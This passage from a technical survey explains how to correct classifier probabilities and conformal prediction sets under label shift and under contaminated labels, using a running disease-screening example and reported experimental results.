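where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute errors over the classes, w_min is the smallest nonzero weight, and κ is the largest weight divided by w_min. The first term is the calibration error on the source, multiplied by twice the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. The second is the error in the weights, which matters most when some class has become much rarer.

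In the running example κ is 4, so the bound allows source errors to grow eightfold. A direct calculation for two classes shows that they grow by at most a factor of κ, and approach that factor only for probabilities near 1. At a probability of 0.857, the factor is about 2. The bound's second term is also pessimistic. If we estimated the prevalence at 23.4% instead of 20%, a difference of one standard error in the earlier BBSE example, the bound would allow the probability of disease to be wrong by 17 percentage points. The actual error is at most 5 points for any patient. The bound is more useful for identifying dangerous shifts than for predicting the size of the error.

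Source calibration error shrinks with the number of cases in each bin. For two classes and ten bins, Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee at 90% confidence allows an error of 17 points with 100 cases per bin and 5.5 points with 1,000. They tested the method on the white wines, this time using logistic regression to predict whether a wine was rated at least 7. They changed the class proportions from 80/20 to 50/50 and used ten bins with equal numbers of cases. On each of four random data splits, reweighting moved the reliability curve from far off the diagonal to close to it. Estimated weights did almost as well as the true ones.

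### Using a few target labels

Sometimes a hospital can obtain labels for a small number of new patients. It could recalibrate on those labels alone, but there would be few in each bin. Sun, Song and Hero, in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, propose a two-stage method for two classes that uses the target labels only to count the classes:

1. Recalibrate the classifier on the source data, using bins with equal numbers of cases.
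2. Estimate the weights by dividing the class proportions among the labelled target cases by those in the source, and reweight the recalibrated probabilities.

Error here means the mean squared difference between the corrected probability and the true frequency of positives among cases with the same original output. It consists of miscalibration and the detail lost by giving every case in a bin the same probability.

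Binning on target labels alone needs a number of labels proportional to ε^(−3/2) to reduce the error to ε. The two-stage method needs a number proportional to 1/ε, given enough source data. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 would take 1,000 times as many target labels with the first approach and 100 times as many with the second. The two-stage method needs fewer target labels because it uses them to estimate only one number, the new prevalence, instead of a frequency for every bin.

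Sun and colleagues simulated a fall in prevalence from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 labelled source cases and 100 labelled target cases. The original classifier was badly underconfident. The table gives average errors over ten runs.

| Method | Miscalibration | Loss of detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate on source labels only | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.019 |
| Recalibrate on target labels only | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
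| Adjust for prevalence only | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Both stages | 0.00019 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |

The typical error, after taking square roots, was about 6 percentage points with both stages and 14 to 23 points with the other methods. Recalibrating on the target labels alone did worst. With 100 labels, there were only about ten positives and four or five bins, so most positives shared the top bin with at least as many negatives.

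The simulation results are more encouraging than the theorem, which in this setting would require about 1,370 target labels for a guarantee at 90% confidence and multiplies the source error by almost 300.

Target labels also may not be worth their cost if they are used only to estimate prevalence. Sun and colleagues point out that methods using unlabelled target cases reach the same 1/ε rate. In the running example, with the source error rates known exactly, one labelled patient provides as much information about prevalence as four unlabelled ones. Collecting more unlabelled cases is therefore cheaper if a label costs much more than four times as much as an unlabelled case. But labels can also show whether the features within each class have changed, which unlabelled data may not reveal.

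### Weighted conformal prediction

Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that the new case is equally likely to hold any rank among the calibration scores, and label shift violates this assumption. Without label shift, if the calibration cases and the new case are shuffled together, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under label shift, a case's probability of being the new one is proportional to its class weight, because the new case is more likely than a calibration case to come from a class that has become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this and use it to derive the coverage guarantee.

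The threshold therefore has to count weights instead of cases. For candidate label y, it is the smallest t for which

Σ_{i: s_i ≤ t} w(Y_i) ≥ (1 − α) [Σ_i w(Y_i) + w(y)],

where s_i and Y_i are the score and label of calibration case i. If no calibration score satisfies this, the threshold is infinite and every set includes y. When all the weights are 1, the formula gives the ordinary threshold. Multiplying every weight by the same constant makes no difference, so only their ratios matter.

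The extra w(y) on the right is the weight of the new case. It depends on the true class, which is unknown, so the procedure tries each label in turn as if it were the true one. Under covariate shift, the weight is known because it depends on the features, which the user can see.

For example, suppose there are 20 calibration cases, ten positives with weight 0.4 each and ten negatives with weight 1.6 each, for a total weight of 4 + 16 = 20. The three highest scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, all from negatives. With a 90% target, the ordinary threshold is the 19th smallest score, 0.90. The weighted thresholds are as follows.

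| Candidate label | Weight required | Weight at or below 0.80 | At or below 0.90 | At or below 0.95 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 × 20.4 = 18.36 | 16.8 | 18.4 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Negative | 0.9 × 21.6 = 19.44 | 16.8 | 18.4 | 20 | 0.95 |

Suppose a new patient has a predicted probability of 0.92 for "positive" and 0.08 for "negative". With one minus the probability as the score, "positive" scores 0.08 and "negative" scores 0.92. The ordinary set is {positive}, while the weighted set contains both labels. The correction makes it harder to rule out "negative" because the classifier sometimes gives that label a low probability when it is correct, and the ratio of negatives to positives is now four times what it was.

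The two thresholds get closer as the calibration set grows, because w(y) becomes a tiny part of the total weight. With a small calibration set, a class with a large weight can end up in every prediction set. For 90% coverage, the threshold for y is infinite unless the total calibration weight is at least nine times w(y). The weights average about 1 over the source, so this takes roughly 9w(y) calibration cases. Trailers in the Singapore and Boston street scenes had a weight of about 26, so with fewer than about 230 calibration cases, every set would include "trailer".

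If the weights are known, weighted conformal prediction covers at least 1 − α of target cases on average, for any classifier and any size of calibration set. With estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage reaches this level in the limit, as the data for estimating the weights grow. Their proof also needs a technical condition, because a small error in the weights can change the threshold a lot. With α = 0.1, for example, if almost exactly 90% of the weight lies at or below one score and the next score is much higher, a tiny error in the weights can move the threshold from one to the other. On the wine data with three ratings, sets built with the true weights came close to the intended coverage, and sets built with BBSE weights fell slightly short.

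### Allowing for errors in the weights

The shortfall can be larger when data are scarce or the shift is extreme. Li and colleagues found that with 100 source and 100 target cases, plugging in estimated weights gave coverage well below 90%, even though the estimates were right on average. The same thing happened on a dataset of news articles with pictures when the target contained only a few of the classes.

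Their remedy takes, for each candidate label, the highest threshold that any weights in the previous section's confidence region would give. If the region contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least 1 − α − δ at any sample size. This holds because a prediction set can miss the true label only if the region excludes the true weights (probability at most δ) or the set built with the true weights also misses the label (probability at most α).

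This guarantee is still an average over possible calibration sets. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, Si, Park and colleagues (2023) aim for a stronger "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, under which the sets cover at least 1 − ε of target cases with probability at least 1 − δ over the data used for calibration. A user with only one calibration set may prefer this.

Si and colleagues first compute an interval for each class weight, using the Gaussian elimination method from the previous section. To choose the threshold, their algorithm keeps each source case with probability proportional to its weight, so that the kept cases resemble a target sample. The threshold also allows for the worst weights within the intervals. The elimination works only if the classifier is reasonably accurate on every class. Otherwise the algorithm would have to divide by intervals that include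 zero, so it returns no answer.

They tested the method on five datasets with tens of thousands of labelled source cases, repeating each experiment 100 times. The shifts were often large. On chest X-rays with six diagnoses, one diagnosis rose from 4.5% to 44.5% of cases. They set δ at 0.0005, so there should be about a 95% chance that all 100 repetitions meet the coverage target.

Their method met the guarantee in every experiment. PAC sets without a correction did not, and neither did PAC sets that treated the estimated weights as exact, so even with this much data it was unsafe to ignore errors in the weights. Weighted conformal prediction also failed to meet it, but that method promises only average coverage. A method based on a cruder worst-case bound also met the guarantee. Its sets were usually larger than theirs, but about the same size when the shift was small and data were limited.

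How much this protection enlarges the prediction sets depends on the shape of the region. Si and colleagues give each weight its own interval, so their region is a box that includes many combinations of weights inconsistent with the data. Li and colleagues prove that their smaller box never gives larger sets than Si and colleagues' box. In their experiments, the sets from either box were still much larger than those from the true weights. The full region, without the box, gave sets close in size to those from the true weights and kept coverage above 90%. But Li and colleagues approximated its threshold by trying 1,000 random points in the region, which can miss the highest value, so the formal guarantee doesn't apply to those sets.

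On the street scenes, where label shift probably doesn't hold exactly, even the true class weights gave coverage below 90%. All the sets that allowed for errors in the weights stayed above 90%, because their extra width happened to make up for a different error. The earlier simulation showed that this protection shrinks with more data.

### A separate threshold for each class

Label-conditional conformal prediction needs no weights. Under label shift, a new case of class y comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases of class y, so the ranking argument still works within each class. Coverage therefore stays at 90% or more for any class proportions, even if nobody notices the shift. Weighted conformal prediction also gives 90% overall, but not necessarily in every class. In the earlier example where class B grew from 25% to 75% of cases, it could reach 90% by covering 99% of class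 A and 87% of class B.

Coverage also stays close to the target when a class has many calibration cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that with n_y calibration cases in class y and no tied scores, coverage of that class is at most 1 − α + 1/(n_y + 1). For a 90% target, coverage is therefore between 90% and 91% with 99 cases, but can be anywhere from 90% to 100% with nine.

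The main drawback of label-conditional sets is that they are larger when classes overlap or calibration data are scarce. Podkopaev and Ramdas compared the two approaches on their three overlapping Gaussian classes, using a small neural network as the classifier and 1,000 repetitions. With about 350 calibration cases and no shift, label-conditional sets were larger than ordinary ones. After the shift, they were about the same size as weighted sets based on the true weights, despite their stronger guarantee. With only about 100 calibration cases, they were again larger.

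The rarest class explains much of this. It made up 10% of the source data, so a calibration set of 100 contains about ten of its cases. About a third of such calibration sets would have fewer than the nine cases needed for a finite threshold, and every prediction set would then include the rare class.

A PAC guarantee that holds for every class at once requires more data. Han and colleagues show that getting a finite threshold for each of K classes, with coverage 1 − α and confidence 1 − δ, requires at least ln(δ/(2K))/ln(1 − α) labelled cases per class. At 90% coverage and 95% confidence, that is 57 cases per class for ten classes and 101 for a thousand. The total rises from 570 to 101,000, and collecting enough cases of a rare class can require a very large sample.

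Han and colleagues derived this formula for labelled target cases, which are necessary when the features within a class may change. Under pure label shift, source cases work equally well. In a controlled test of such a shift, thresholds from source data gave close to the intended coverage in every class. On real shifts in action-recognition and image data, thresholds from source data sometimes helped, but sometimes left individual classes badly covered even when marginal coverage looked good.

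They also prove that unlabelled target data can't solve this problem in general. The same unlabelled data can be consistent with two target populations that need different thresholds, so a rule that is safe for both must give unnecessarily large sets for one. In the previous section's example, unlabelled scores can't distinguish a milder disease from a fall in prevalence. The source threshold for "positive" covers only 60% of positives if the disease has become milder, but still covers 90% if only prevalence has changed.

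### What each correction needs

| Correction | Target data | Source labels for calibration | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted bins | Unlabelled cases | Many in every bin | Approximately calibrated probabilities |
| Two-stage recalibration | A small labelled sample | Many in every bin | Approximately calibrated probabilities |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Unlabelled cases | For 90% coverage, about nine times the largest class weight or more | Average coverage, guaranteed only in the limit if the weights are estimates |
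| Sets that allow for errors in the weights | Unlabelled cases | Many, with enough in each class to measure the classifier's errors | Guaranteed coverage at any sample size, with larger sets |
| Label-conditional conformal prediction | None | For 90% coverage, at least nine per class and preferably many more | Guaranteed average coverage in every class |

When every class has at least a hundred calibration cases, label-conditional prediction sets are the safest choice because they need no estimate of the shift. When many classes are rare, weighted sets are more practical. Someone who has to compare the risk of treatment with the risk of disease still needs corrected probabilities.

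All five corrections need correct source labels. With contaminated labels, the class frequencies in each bin are wrong and the per-class thresholds can be too loose or too strict. Reweighting can't repair this, because the recorded classes may not satisfy the label shift assumption even when the true classes do. When annotators miss positives, as in the running example, the share of patients recorded as negative who have the disease falls when prevalence falls. The typical features of this group therefore change, and no weights on the recorded classes can account for that.

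## Estimating label error rates and correcting probabilities

A user who knows the annotators' error rates can often correct for contaminated labels. As before, let a be the chance that annotators label a negative example positive, and b the chance that they label a positive example positive. The correction is simple arithmetic, but finding a and b is harder because the observed labels alone don't determine them.

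### Corrected labels

Hanada and Futami code an observed label A as 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and replace it with

(A − a)/(b − a).

A averages a among truly negative examples and b among truly positive ones, so the corrected label averages 0 and 1 respectively. If errors depend only on the true class, the average corrected label among examples with the same classifier output equals the share that are truly positive, apart from sampling error.

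In the running example, a = 0 and b = 0.4, so a recorded positive counts as 2.5 and a recorded negative as 0. Of the 350 patients with high scores, 120 have a positive label, so the true number of positives is 120 × 2.5 = 300. The correction brings the high-score frequency from 0.343 back to 0.857, and the other two back to 0.5 and 0.143. Corrected labels can also be below zero. If a privacy program flips 20% of labels in each class, a positive counts as 1.33 and a negative as −0.33, so only averages of the corrected labels make sense as probabilities.

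To recalibrate by binning, Hanada and Futami average the corrected labels in each bin and clip the result to between 0 and 1. For Platt and temperature scaling, they use the corrected label U in the usual log loss, −U log p − (1 − U) log(1 − p). If U = 2.5, for example, this loss falls without limit as p approaches 1, so they restrict the fitted parameters to a fixed range.

Penso uses the same idea for several classes. Within each bin, C is the table of predictions against true labels and C̃ is the table of predictions against observed labels. If errors depend only on the true class, C̃ = CT, so multiplying C̃ by the inverse of T recovers C, and the diagonal of C gives the bin's true accuracy. Penso then chooses the temperature that brings confidence closest to these corrected accuracies. On the skin lesions described earlier, temperature scaling left a calibration error of 18.8% with contaminated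 labels, 3.0% with the correction, and 2.0% with clean labels. On the tissue images, the correction reduced the error from 13.0% to 2.4%. In both cases Penso supplied the true contamination rate.

The correction makes the estimates noisier because dividing by b − a multiplies the sampling error of an observed frequency, by 2.5 in the running example. With 350 high-score patients, the corrected frequency has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for correct labels, and matching the precision of 100 correct labels would take about 1,150 contaminated ones. The number needed rises steeply as b approaches a. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, a positive label would count as 7 and a negative one as −3, and matching 100 correct labels at mid scores would take about 9,100 contaminated ones. When b equals a, the labels carry no information about the class and the formula divides by zero.

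### Why one set of labels is not enough

An analyst in the running example sees positive labels on 5.7% of low-score patients, 20% of mid-score patients and 34.3% of high-score patients. The true values are a = 0 and b = 0.4, with disease probabilities of 0.143, 0.5 and 0.857. But the same frequencies would appear if the labels were perfect and the disease rarer, or if a were 0.05 and b were 0.35, with disease probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. Any a up to 0.057 combined with any b from 0.343 upwards fits exactly. Having the same annotators label more patients would measure the three frequencies more precisely, but it wouldn't show which combination is correct.

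*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) points out that, in general, the observed label probabilities determine the true ones if T is known, but if T and the true probabilities are both unknown, many combinations of the two give the same observed probabilities. This ambiguity extends to calibration error. Hanada and Futami construct two populations with identical classifier outputs and observed labels, but the classifier's ECE is 12.5% in one and 15.6% in the other.

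If we plot the observed frequencies against the classifier's probabilities, we can read a and b off the ends of the line only if we trust those probabilities, in which case we have no reason to recalibrate.

### Known randomisation, clean samples and certain cases

Deliberate randomisation is the easiest case, because its designer chooses T. Penso describes randomised response, the standard mechanism for K classes, which keeps the true label with probability R/(R + K − 1) and otherwise picks one of the other labels at random. Each recorded label is then at most R times as probable under one true class as under another, so a smaller R gives more privacy. With R = 4, the mechanism keeps 80% of labels with two classes but only 31% with ten.

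A small clean sample can also be used to estimate b, but the estimate may be imprecise. Suppose a hospital gives a definitive test to 200 randomly chosen patients, 100 of them have the disease, and the annotators had caught 40 of those 100. The estimate of b would be 0.4, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The corrected high-score probability would be 0.98 if the estimate were 0.35, and 0.76 if it were 0.45. The hospital would do better to use the definitive results directly. About 70 of the 200 patients would have high scores, enough to measure the disease frequency in that group to within about 4 points, whereas the error in b alone adds more than 10 points of error to the corrected probability. Estimating b is more useful when the classifier has many distinct outputs, so that each bin would hold few clean labels, or when the same annotators will label much more data.

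A third source of information is cases whose class is certain, called anchor points. If a patient definitely has the disease, that patient gets a positive label with probability b. The usual method trains a model to predict the observed label, finds the case with the highest predicted probability of label i, and uses the model's predicted probabilities for that case as row i of T.

The method is biased in the running example because no score makes the class certain. It would estimate b = 0.343 from the high scores and a = 0.057 from the low ones, giving corrected disease probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. An analyst who knows that a = 0 can use a simpler method, which *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) attributes to Elkan and Noto. It estimates b as the share of labelled cases in the region where the positives lie. In the example, it would also give b = 0.343 and assign every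 high-score patient a disease probability of 1.

The anchor-point method also relies on a model's estimate for a single case, which can be badly wrong. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, cite the best possible rate for such estimates, which deteriorates quickly as features are added. With ten features and a smoothness parameter of 1, halving the error can take about 4,000 times as much data. They replace the single case with a group:

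1. For each class i, train a scoring function on half of the data to separate observed label i from all other labels.
2. On the other half, choose the score cut-off that gives the purest group of cases with label i, subject to a minimum group size.
3. Use the label frequencies in that group as row i of T.

The sampling error now shrinks with the square root of the group size, as for any ordinary average, but a larger group usually contains more cases from other classes. De Juan and colleagues prove that the resulting bias is at most a multiple of the share of other classes in the purest available group, plus an allowance for failing to find that group. The multiplier is 2/(T(i,i) − max_{k≠i} T(k,i)), which is large when the annotators use label i almost as often for some other class as for class i itself. In the running example, the multiplier is 5 and the purest group of positives is one-seventh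 negative, so even with unlimited data the bound allows an error of 0.71 in b, far more than the actual error, which would be 0.057.

Other methods estimate T while training the classifier. Penso tried this on chest X-rays with 14 diseases and a "no finding" class that made up over 60% of the images. With 5% of labels wrong, temperature scaling that ignored the contamination left a calibration error of 5.9%. Correcting with the estimated T raised the error to 12.8%, while correcting with the true T lowered it to 4.3%. With 20% of labels wrong, correcting with the estimated T reduced the error from 12.0% to 7.3%. Penso attributes the poor estimate to the unequal class sizes. Without the "no finding" images, the estimated T improved calibration at every contamination rate tested.

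### Two annotators and two groups of scores

Repeated labels show how often annotators agree, but two annotators are not enough by themselves to determine the error rates. Suppose half of all cases are positive and each annotator is equally accurate on both classes. If they agree 62% of the time, their error rates could be 10% and 35%, or 20% and 30%, because both pairs produce the same distribution of answers.

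Hanada and Futami show that it's enough to split the cases into two groups by the classifier's score. To apply their method to the running example, we call the annotator who misses 60% of positives annotator 1 and add an annotator 2 with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8. The expected counts for 1,000 patients are as follows.

| Group | Patients | Annotator 1 positive | Annotator 2 positive | Both positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
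| Low or mid score | 650 | 80 | 205 | 64 |
| High score | 350 | 120 | 245 | 96 |

There are six unknowns, namely a and b for each annotator and the prevalence in each group, and the table supplies six frequencies. The solution takes four steps:

1. Compare the groups. Annotator 1's rate of positive labels rises from 12.3% to 34.3%, and annotator 2's from 31.5% to 70%. Each rise equals b − a times the difference in prevalence, so the ratio of the rises, 1.75, is the ratio of the two annotators' values of b − a.
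2. Measure the excess agreement within each group. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both annotators would record 0.123 × 0.315 = 3.9% of the first group as positive. In fact they do so for 9.8%, because both respond to the disease. The excess is 0.0596 in the first group and 0.0343 in the second.
3. Divide each excess by 1.75 to eliminate annotator 2. The result equals (q − a₁)(b₁ − q), where q is annotator 1's rate of positive labels in that group. This gives two equations, (0.123 − a₁)(b₁ − 0.123) = 0.0341 and (0.343 − a₁)(b₁ − 0.343) = 0.0196. They have one solution, a₁ = 0 and b₁ = 0.4.
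4. Substitute these values back to get a₂ = 0.1, b₂ = 0.8 and prevalences of 31% and 86% in the two groups.

Hui and Walter solved the same equations in 1980 for two imperfect diagnostic tests used in two populations with different prevalences. Here the score groups replace the populations. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated, but its score must separate the classes well enough for prevalence to differ between the groups. If the prevalences are close, step 1 divides one small difference by another and the answer becomes unstable.

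With three or more annotators, the labels alone are enough to estimate the error rates, without the score. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of answers, which give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. This is the two-class version of a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The model is usually fitted with EM, used earlier to estimate class proportions, which here also estimates the annotators' error rates. EM can stop at a solution that is not the best one.

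Both methods assume that b exceeds a for at least one specified annotator, since otherwise we could swap the two classes without changing the data. They also assume that annotators make their errors independently once the true class is fixed. The second assumption is the weaker one. If annotator 2 copied annotator 1, the equations would give a = 0 and b = 1 for both, and the analyst would conclude that the labels were perfect. Annotators who follow the same mistaken guideline produce a milder version of this error. With two annotators and two groups, the solution uses all six frequencies, leaving none to test the assumptions. Four annotators give 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, which makes some checks possible.

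Once the error rates are known, Hanada and Futami average the annotators' corrected labels, giving each a weight inversely proportional to the variance that its errors add. At a prevalence of π, that variance is

[(1 − π)a(1 − a) + πb(1 − b)]/(b − a)².

In the example it is 0.75 for annotator 1 and 0.26 for annotator 2, so the weights are about 25% and 75%.

### Measuring calibration without true labels

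The noise-corrected ECE replaces the observed frequency in each bin with the average corrected label:

Σ_b (n_b/n) × |average corrected label in b − average predicted probability in b|.

In the running example, the classifier's ECE is 0.30 when measured with the observed labels. With corrected labels it is zero, which is right because the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Hanada and Futami bound the estimate's error by the sum of three parts. The first comes from binning, which can hide errors that cancel within a bin. The second is sampling error, which is larger than with clean labels and whose term in the bound is proportional to 1/(b − a). The third comes from mistakes in the estimated rates. If we used 0.5 for b when the true value was 0.4, we would report an ECE of 0.10 instead of zero, however many patients we had.

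Even with the correct error rates, the ECE estimate tends to be too high when the classifier is well calibrated, because taking absolute values turns random gaps in either direction into positive ones. In a simulation with 8,000 cases, three annotators and a true ECE of zero, the average estimate was 2.0% when half the cases were used to estimate the error rates and the other half to estimate the ECE. Using all the cases for both lowered it to 1.3%. The theory allows this reuse if the analyst fixes the classifier and the bins beforehand.

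The main recalibration test used the four tabular datasets with simulated annotators described earlier. The classifiers' average ECE against the original labels was 8.0% before recalibration. The table gives the average afterwards.

| Method | Fitted to averaged votes | Fitted to corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 14.8% | 6.3% |
| Platt scaling | 12.0% | 2.5% |
| Binning | 10.1% | 1.4% |

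Hanada and Futami estimated the error rates from the simulated labels, using ten score groups. The typical error in a rate was 1.7 percentage points with two annotators and about 1.2 with three or four. Conditions were favourable because the simulated annotators met the assumptions exactly. Even so, corrected temperature scaling worsened calibration on one dataset, a survey of medical spending, raising the ECE from 10.7% to 12.1%.

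An unsuitable recalibration method leaves a classifier miscalibrated even when the labels are correct. In another simulation, the classifier's log-odds needed both a new slope and a new intercept. Temperature scaling left an ECE of 6.6% with either clean or corrected labels, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.6% with clean labels and 1.0% with corrected ones.

The earlier experiment, in which people labeled photographs of animals and vehicles, is the most informative because nobody designed the errors to fit the model. Hanada and Futami estimated the error rates from the human labels alone and kept the dataset's reference labels for the final check.

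| Classifier | ECE against average votes | Noise-corrected ECE | ECE against reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.83% | 2.44% | 2.13% |
| Binning on average votes | 0.45% | 4.70% | 4.35% |
| Binning on corrected labels | 4.29% | 0.48% | 0.47% |

Judged by the average votes, the second classifier is the best and the third the worst, but the reference labels reverse this order. The noise-corrected ECE agrees with the reference labels without using them. This evidence is encouraging but limited because it comes from one dataset with two easily distinguished classes, and all the fits shared the same test images.

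### When errors depend on the features

The correction can fail badly if annotators miss some positives more often than others. In the earlier example where they catch positives only at high scores, b is still 0.4, so the correction multiplies the observed frequencies of 0, 0 and 0.571 by 2.5 to get 0, 0 and 1.43. With the last value capped at 1, the ECE against the true labels is 0.25. This is only slightly better than the 0.30 from recalibrating to the uncorrected labels, and worse than the original classifier, which was perfectly calibrated.

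A frequency of 1.43 is an obvious warning, but milder cases give no warning. If the annotators identified 25% of positives with low scores, 35% with mid scores and 45% with high scores, b would still be 0.4, and the corrected probabilities would be 0.09, 0.44 and 0.96. These look reasonable but make the classifier overconfident.

Extra annotators help less here because they tend to miss the same difficult patients, so their errors aren't independent. Estimating a separate error rate for every case would also require more data. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that two labels per case can't identify case-specific error rates, even when the labels are independent. The two labels have the same chance of being positive, so they provide only two separate equations for three unknowns. At least three informative labels per case are necessary. A practical compromise is to estimate separate rates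 within broad score groups, but each group needs enough cases and annotators to identify its rates.

### Down-weighting labels that the classifier contradicts

Some methods avoid estimating T altogether. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, propose a version of isotonic regression for two classes that gives less weight to suspicious labels. LWCal (loss-weighted calibration) has three steps:

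1. For each calibration case, compute the loss ℓ = −log(probability that the classifier gave to the observed label).
2. Give the case the weight 1/(1 + e^((ℓ − m)/(1.4826s))), where m is the median loss and s is the median distance of the losses from m. Raise any weight below 0.05 to 0.05.
3. Fit isotonic regression with these weights.

A label to which the classifier gave a very low probability has little influence on the result. The method needs neither clean labels nor an estimated error rate.

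Liu and colleagues tested it with random forests on nine small tabular tasks, three of them synthetic. They contaminated both the training and the calibration labels, and measured ECE on clean test labels. The table averages results over two kinds of label error, random flips in both classes and errors that mostly turned positives into negatives.

| Contamination rate | Uncorrected classifier | Isotonic regression | LWCal |
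|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 19.7% | 15.1% | 7.4% |
| 30% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 12.7% |
| 40% | 18.5% | 16.6% | 19.8% |

LWCal was clearly the best of the three up to 30% contamination, but the worst at 40%. This is probably because a classifier trained on so many wrong labels is often wrong itself, so its disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. Liu and colleagues also tried a variant that moves back towards the original probabilities when the classifier disagrees with more than 29% of the labels. At 40% contamination, its ECE of 20.0% was no better than LWCal's, although its log loss was lower. They recommend checking the labels at that point instead of looking for a stronger correction.

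The type of label error matters as much as the rate. When labels were flipped at random, LWCal had an average ECE of 8.0%, compared with 15.1% for isotonic regression. When annotators mostly missed positives, LWCal had 14.6% and isotonic regression 14.4%, so the weighting brought no benefit.

In the running example, LWCal would turn the observed frequencies of 0.057, 0.2 and 0.343 into 0.02, 0.2 and 0.67. It helps at high scores, where the classifier gives the false negative labels a low probability. At mid scores the classifier gives both labels a probability of 0.5, so they receive equal weight and the error stays. The resulting ECE is 0.20, lower than the 0.30 from ordinary recalibration but far higher than if this classifier were left alone. Correcting with the true a and b would bring the ECE to zero.

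LWCal can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a hard case. Suppose every label in the source population of the running example were correct. One in seven high-score patients would really be negative, but LWCal would down-weight their labels, moving the high-score probability from 0.857 to 0.98 and the low-score probability from 0.143 to 0.02. The effect is extreme here because the classifier has only three outputs, which makes s zero and gives every contradicted label the minimum weight. In general, though, down-weighting surprising labels makes the classifier look more accurate than it is and makes its probabilities too extreme.

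This tendency may have been partly useful in the experiments, because training on contaminated labels pulls a classifier's probabilities towards the middle. Liu and colleagues checked whether the weighting harmed the smaller class, whose members are often harder to recognise. Calibration error in that class fell from 38.4% to 30.2% on average, but it fell more in the larger class, so the gap between the two widened from 14.0 to 22.3 percentage points.

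## Building prediction sets from contaminated labels

We can use the error matrix T to correct the threshold for prediction sets as well as the probabilities. If we know T, we can estimate what share of the true labels the sets would contain at any threshold, then choose the threshold at which this estimate reaches 90%. We don't need to know which calibration labels are wrong.

### The threshold under uniform contamination

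The simplest version is Noise-Aware Conformal Prediction, which Penso and colleagues designed for uniform contamination. As before, ε is the chance that a random label replaces the true one. Rearranging the earlier identity gives

F_true = (F_observed − ε F_random)/(1 − ε),

where the three terms are the coverage of true, observed and random labels at the same threshold. The method has four steps:

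1. For a candidate threshold, build the prediction set of every calibration case.
2. Measure F_observed, the share of sets that contain the observed label, and F_random, the average set size divided by K.
3. Calculate F_true from the formula.
4. Repeat for other thresholds, and choose the one at which F_true equals 1 − α.

Suppose there are 100 classes, ε is 0.2, and the sets contain 3 labels on average at the right threshold. F_random is then 0.03, so sets that cover 90% of the true labels cover 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 72.6% of the observed ones. The right threshold is therefore the 72.6% quantile of the observed scores, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would use the 90% quantile.

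The method tries many thresholds because the user doesn't know the average set size in advance. Penso and colleagues narrow the search by proving that the right threshold lies between two quantiles of the observed scores, at levels (1 − α)(1 − ε)/(1 − ε/K) and 1 − α + αε. In this example the levels are 72.1% and 92%. The estimate of F_true is a difference between two rising quantities, so it can fall as the threshold rises. If several thresholds fit, the method takes the largest.

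### Other error matrices

For any other T, the user needs a table instead of two numbers. Let A(i, j) be the share of calibration cases that have observed label j and a prediction set containing label i. If labeling errors depend only on the true class, A equals the corresponding table for true labels multiplied by T. Multiplying A by the inverse of T therefore recovers the table for true labels, and the sum of its diagonal is the coverage of the true labels.

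In the running example, the inverse of T counts each observed positive as 2.5 positives and −1.5 negatives, and each observed negative as one negative. Take a threshold of 0.5. Of 1,000 patients, 180 are observed positives with "positive" in their set, 80 are observed positives with "negative" in their set, and 570 are observed negatives with "negative" in their set. The estimated coverage of true labels is

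2.5 × 0.18 − 1.5 × 0.08 + 0.57 = 0.90,

which is correct. The user can keep the threshold at 0.5, whereas ordinary calibration would raise it to 0.857 and put both labels in every set.

### A threshold for each class

Sesia and colleagues use the same idea to guarantee label-conditional coverage. They start from the reverse matrix M, which gives the probability of each true class for a given observed label. Let V be its inverse, and let G_k(t | l) be the share of cases with observed label l whose sets contain label k at threshold t. The coverage inflation for class k is

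Δ_k(t) = Σ_l V(k, l) G_k(t | l) − G_k(t | k).

The calibration data let us estimate every G, and therefore Δ_k. For the negative class in the running example, V(negative, negative) is 1.6 and V(negative, positive) is −0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the sets contain "negative" for 71.25% of observed negatives and 40% of observed positives. Coverage of true negatives is therefore 1.6 × 0.7125 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.90, and inflation is 0.1875.

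The threshold for class k is the smallest calibration score t in that class for which

G_k(t | k) ≥ 1 − α − Δ̂_k(t) + m_k.

Here Δ̂_k is the estimated inflation, and m_k is a safety margin for sampling error. If no score qualifies, every set includes label k. With this margin, average coverage is at least 1 − α in every class, however inaccurate the classifier is.

The margin can be large. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases with the rarest observed label. For negatives in the running example, it is about 18 percentage points with 1,000 patients and 6 points with 10,000. With 1,000 patients, the method would have to aim for 108% coverage, so every set would include "negative".

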